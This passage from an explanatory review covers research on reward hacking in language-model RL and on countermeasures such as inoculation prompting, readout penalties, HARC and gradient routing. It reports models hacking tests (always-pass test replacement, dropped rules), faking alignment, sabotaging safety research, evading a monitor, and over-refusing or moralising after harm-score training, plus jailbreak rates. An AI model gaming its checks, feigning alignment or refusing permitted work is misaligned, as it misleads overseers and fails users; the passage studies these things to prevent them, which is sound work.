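A developer can also keep the reward the same and change the model's judgement. In inoculation prompting (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025), the developer explicitly requests the unwanted behaviour during training, for example by telling the model to hard-code a solution that passes the tests, and drops the request afterwards.

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic applied this to reinforcement learning in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025). They taught a model about possible hacks through synthetic documents and then trained it on coding environments from Anthropic's production training. Models that learned to hack also pretended to be aligned, cooperated with malicious actors and sabotaged safety research. When a system prompt framed hacking as acceptable, the models still hacked but didn't become broadly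 misaligned. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* lists this framing as one of three measures that worked, alongside preventing the hacks and making safety training more varied.

The toy policy suggests why permission might help. The reward for the shortcut stays the same, but the prompt moves *e* from −1 ("this is a cheat") towards +1 ("this is acceptable"). Suppose *w* starts at 1 and *b* at 0, both learn at the same speed, and training stops when the policy takes 95% of shortcuts. The developer then removes the prompt, and *e* returns to −1:

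| Judgement during training | Final readout *w* | Final tendency *b* | Shortcuts taken without the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (a cheat) | −0.97 | 1.97 | 95% |
| 0 (neutral) | 1.00 | 2.94 | 87% |
| +1 (acceptable) | 1.97 | 0.97 | 27% |

The policy also took 27% of the shortcuts it judged to be cheats before training. If the prompt makes the shortcut fully acceptable, training strengthens both the readout of the model's judgement and its general tendency to take shortcuts, and the two effects cancel out once the prompt is removed. A prompt that only neutralises the judgement gives little protection. Rewarding an action that the model approves of also doesn't push the model towards a malicious character, which could explain Anthropic's result.

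*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) replicated the effect with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on coding problems with deliberately wrong tests. Runs that learned to hack without an inoculation prompt scored between 0.25 and 0.36 on a combined measure of misalignment. Runs with a prompt calling reward hacking "aligned behavior in this case" scored about the same as models that never learned to hack.

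They then tried to change the model's view of hacking before reward training. They trained it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. The model came to describe hacking favourably, even when challenged, and approved more of its own hacks. But after the same reward training, it became more misaligned than the model that hadn't been trained on the documents, with scores between 0.37 and 0.55.

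So a model's stated opinion of hacking may be a poor guide to the judgement that matters during training. The documents may have changed what the model writes about hacking without changing *e* at the moment it hacks, but Jose and Stastny didn't measure its internal states. Documents of this kind can influence later training, because another set, which described reward hackers as judging actions by their consequences, made models reason that way after they learned to hack. Jose and Stastny suggest it's easier to add a new association than to override the existing one between hacking and misalignment.

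Inoculation might also work by tying the behaviour to the training prompt, so the behaviour disappears when the prompt does. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (2026), Riché and Warncke weakened this tie by rephrasing the inoculation prompt during training, which restored the desired behaviour but also increased unwanted behaviour. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that two Qwen models, trained with an extra sentence about how the test would pass, hacked nearly every time with that sentence in the prompt and almost never without it. The sentence doesn't describe hacking as acceptable, so a tie to the prompt explains this result better than a change in judgement.

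In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues found that inoculated models could pass standard tests and still misbehave when a system prompt resembled the inoculation prompt. This happened even when the new prompt had the opposite meaning, which wouldn't be expected if the inoculation prompt worked only by giving permission. They used supervised fine-tuning, and the effect was smaller when the training data came from the model itself or included written reasoning. Reinforcement learning usually has both features, so it may leave less of this hidden misalignment.

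If meaning matters, describing hacks as worse should also make the wider misalignment worse. MacDiarmid and colleagues found this in reinforcement learning, according to Jose's *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment generalization?* (2026), but Jose couldn't reproduce it with supervised fine-tuning. Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute replicated MacDiarmid and colleagues' Anthropic study with open models and found the highest average misalignment with the prompt that asked for hacks. The misalignment rates were mostly low and the error bars wide, so this is weak evidence against inoculation.

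Preventing the hacking itself seems harder than preventing its wider effects. In *Steering RL Training*, inoculation prompts gave only modest protection. After the prompt was removed, some runs hacked rarely and others almost all the time. The prompt that protected best also reduced coding performance the most. These results don't contradict Anthropic's, because the benchmark didn't measure wider misalignment. In the toy policy, an inoculation prompt that only partly changed the judgement would also leave much of the hacking in place.

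Prohibiting hacks while still rewarding them leaves the reward in conflict with the model's judgement, which may be why prohibitions only delayed and reduced hacking in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*.

### Training the readout directly

A developer can also act on the readout without changing the reward or the judgement. Fel and colleagues did this to make a model rely less on a signal for sycophancy, its tendency to agree with the user. During DPO, the open model OLMo 3 becomes more likely to change its answer to a factual question when the user objects. Most of the preferred responses in its training data come from Qwen3-32B, and most of the rejected ones from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. The larger model is more than ten times as sycophantic, but a language model judge found sycophancy in less than 1% of the data, and more often in the rejected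 responses. OLMo therefore seems to learn sycophancy from the overall difference between the two sources.

The team estimated a direction for sycophancy and penalised the model's reliance on it. They calculated how sensitive the model's preference between two responses was to that direction, multiplied this by how active the direction was, and used the square of the result as the penalty. In the toy policy with *e* = ±1, the penalty is λw², which pulls the readout towards zero at the rate 2λw. If reward fully agrees with the judgement and λ is 1, the readout settles at about 0.12 instead of continuing to grow.

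With this penalty, OLMo kept its gains on six benchmarks, and sycophancy stayed close to its level before DPO. A newly fitted probe could still detect sycophancy perfectly, so the model hadn't lost the concept. The method also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters. Filtering the data, adjusting the reward for individual examples and inoculation prompting did about as well as lowering the learning rate.

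This result supports the distinction between a judgement and its readout more than it supports the correlation account. The preference data still favoured sycophancy, so the penalty kept the readout small without changing the correlation. The penalty's formula also matters, since other penalties on reliance failed. The sycophancy measure counts every change of answer after an objection, including changes from wrong to right, so a model that simply never changed its answers would score well.

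*HARC* aims for the opposite result, a closer link between recognising harm and refusing. On harmful requests, its fine-tuning raises the harmfulness signal and the refusal signal together, and on harmless ones it keeps both low. It does this at the end of the request and again over the first 32 tokens of the reply, because a model can recognise harm as it writes even if a jailbreak hid it in the request. The training also includes ordinary examples of refusals. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

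| Share of requests | Original model | Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data | *HARC* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful jailbreaks, average of four methods | 43.0% | 15.7% | 9.2% |
| Successful jailbreaks that disguise the request as code | 35.0% | 45.5% | 29.0% |
| Harmless requests refused | 10.9% | 23.9% | 3.5% |

Ordinary fine-tuning made the model refuse more harmless requests, which is what a general tendency to refuse would produce. *HARC* made the model less likely both to refuse harmless requests and to comply with harmful ones, which suggests that its refusals became better matched to harm. It helped least with requests disguised as code, where the model barely detected any harm. This fits the idea that training can more easily use a judgement the model already has than create a new one.

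However, this is supervised fine-tuning, so it doesn't test what reward would do. The method also trains the two signals to rise together without requiring one to depend on the other, so these results don't show that the readout is stronger. The new behaviour is fragile, because someone with access to the model's weights can undo it with about 160 harmful examples. The toy policy would predict this, since training can quickly change the readout of an established judgement.

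### Confining the learning to a part that can be deleted

Gradient routing lets the model learn the unwanted behaviour but controls where in the network that learning happens. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) added two sets of neurons to each layer, one to keep and one to delete. Training updated only the neurons to be deleted when a monitor flagged an attempt as a hack, and updated both sets otherwise. The monitor never changed the reward, so the model gained no extra reward by evading the monitor.

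In this version of the toy policy, *b* and *w* each have a permanent part and a temporary part. If the policy always judges the shortcut to be a cheat, reward training raises the general tendency and reverses the readout, as before. But if the monitor catches every shortcut, both changes occur in the temporary part. Deleting that part restores the original readout, and the policy again takes 27% of shortcuts.

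Real monitors miss some hacks, so Ward and colleagues designed theirs to miss some too. They trained Qwen3-8B to solve Countdown problems and return both a solution and a function to test it. The model could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passed, by removing the rule that it must use each number once, or by substituting an easier problem. The monitor detected only the first cheat. When the monitor penalised that cheat, the model stopped replacing the test but removed the rule in about 26% of attempts.

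With gradient routing, the model replaced the test in up to 38% of attempts during training. After the team deleted the temporary neurons, cheating of every kind fell almost to zero. On a version of the task where cheating was impossible, the model's solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. When the team added and deleted the same neurons without routing, the model still cheated about 22% of the time, so the deletion alone doesn't explain the result.

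This fits the idea that conflict changes whichever parameters the reward is allowed to update. But gradient routing would work even if the model had no judgement of cheating, because deleting the temporary neurons could remove the skill or the habit. Ward and colleagues suggest several reasons why it also stopped cheats that the monitor couldn't detect. A model that already earns full reward by replacing the test has little to gain from trying other cheats. The temporary neurons might also make all cheating more likely during training, leaving less for the permanent neurons to learn, or they might absorb most of what the model learns from undetected cheats.

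The second explanation resembles inoculation. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters Improve Upon Inoculation Prompting*, train a removable component on the unwanted behaviour, freeze it while the model learns the main task, and then discard it. Gradient routing did better than this method in a supervised experiment by Ward and colleagues, so inoculation by a fixed component probably isn't the whole explanation.

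Deleting the temporary neurons can also remove useful skills, and gradient routing often performs worse on the main task than a reward penalty. If the full model cheats on every attempt, it produces no honest solutions for training to reinforce. Ward and colleagues therefore also trained the permanent neurons on their own, using LeetCode problems that didn't allow cheating. This extra training made little difference in Countdown, but without it, performance on the main task fell almost to zero in two of six simpler environments.

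### When the judgement is mistaken

Bringing reward into line with a model's judgement can also reinforce its mistakes. In the toy policy, adding the judgement to the reward strengthens the readout of that judgement, accurate or not. A model that mistakes an unusual but correct solution for a cheat could learn to avoid that kind of solution.

A larger penalty makes wrong verdicts more harmful. If a cheat earns as much as a real solution, making it earn less than a failure requires a penalty larger than the difference in reward between solving the problem and failing it. But then a correct solution wrongly marked as a cheat also earns less than a failure. In *Steering RL Training*, a language model judge caught 85–95% of hacks, but only about half of its verdicts during training were right. Penalties based on those verdicts still protected against hacking, but the model being trained learned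 much less about coding.

The risk is greater when the judgement supplies the whole reward. Yeung and Ramaswamy's model lost accuracy when it was trained only on a probe's score. Fel and colleagues used an internal harmfulness score as the reward for two chat models, with a KL penalty to keep them close to the originals. Measured harmfulness on jailbreak prompts fell from about 0.70 to 0.01. But the models refused 14–20% of safe requests, up from 2%, and with longer training their answers turned into long moralising passages or repeated refusals.

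In Countdown, the model still had to solve the problem to earn the task reward, so lowering its internal score wasn't enough. A task reward can limit the damage from a mistaken judgement, but it can't correct the judgement where the task reward is wrong.

With gradient routing, the model still gets the full reward when the monitor wrongly flags a correct solution, but what it learns from that solution goes into the temporary neurons. Deleting those neurons loses some useful learning, but the model has had no incentive to avoid such solutions.
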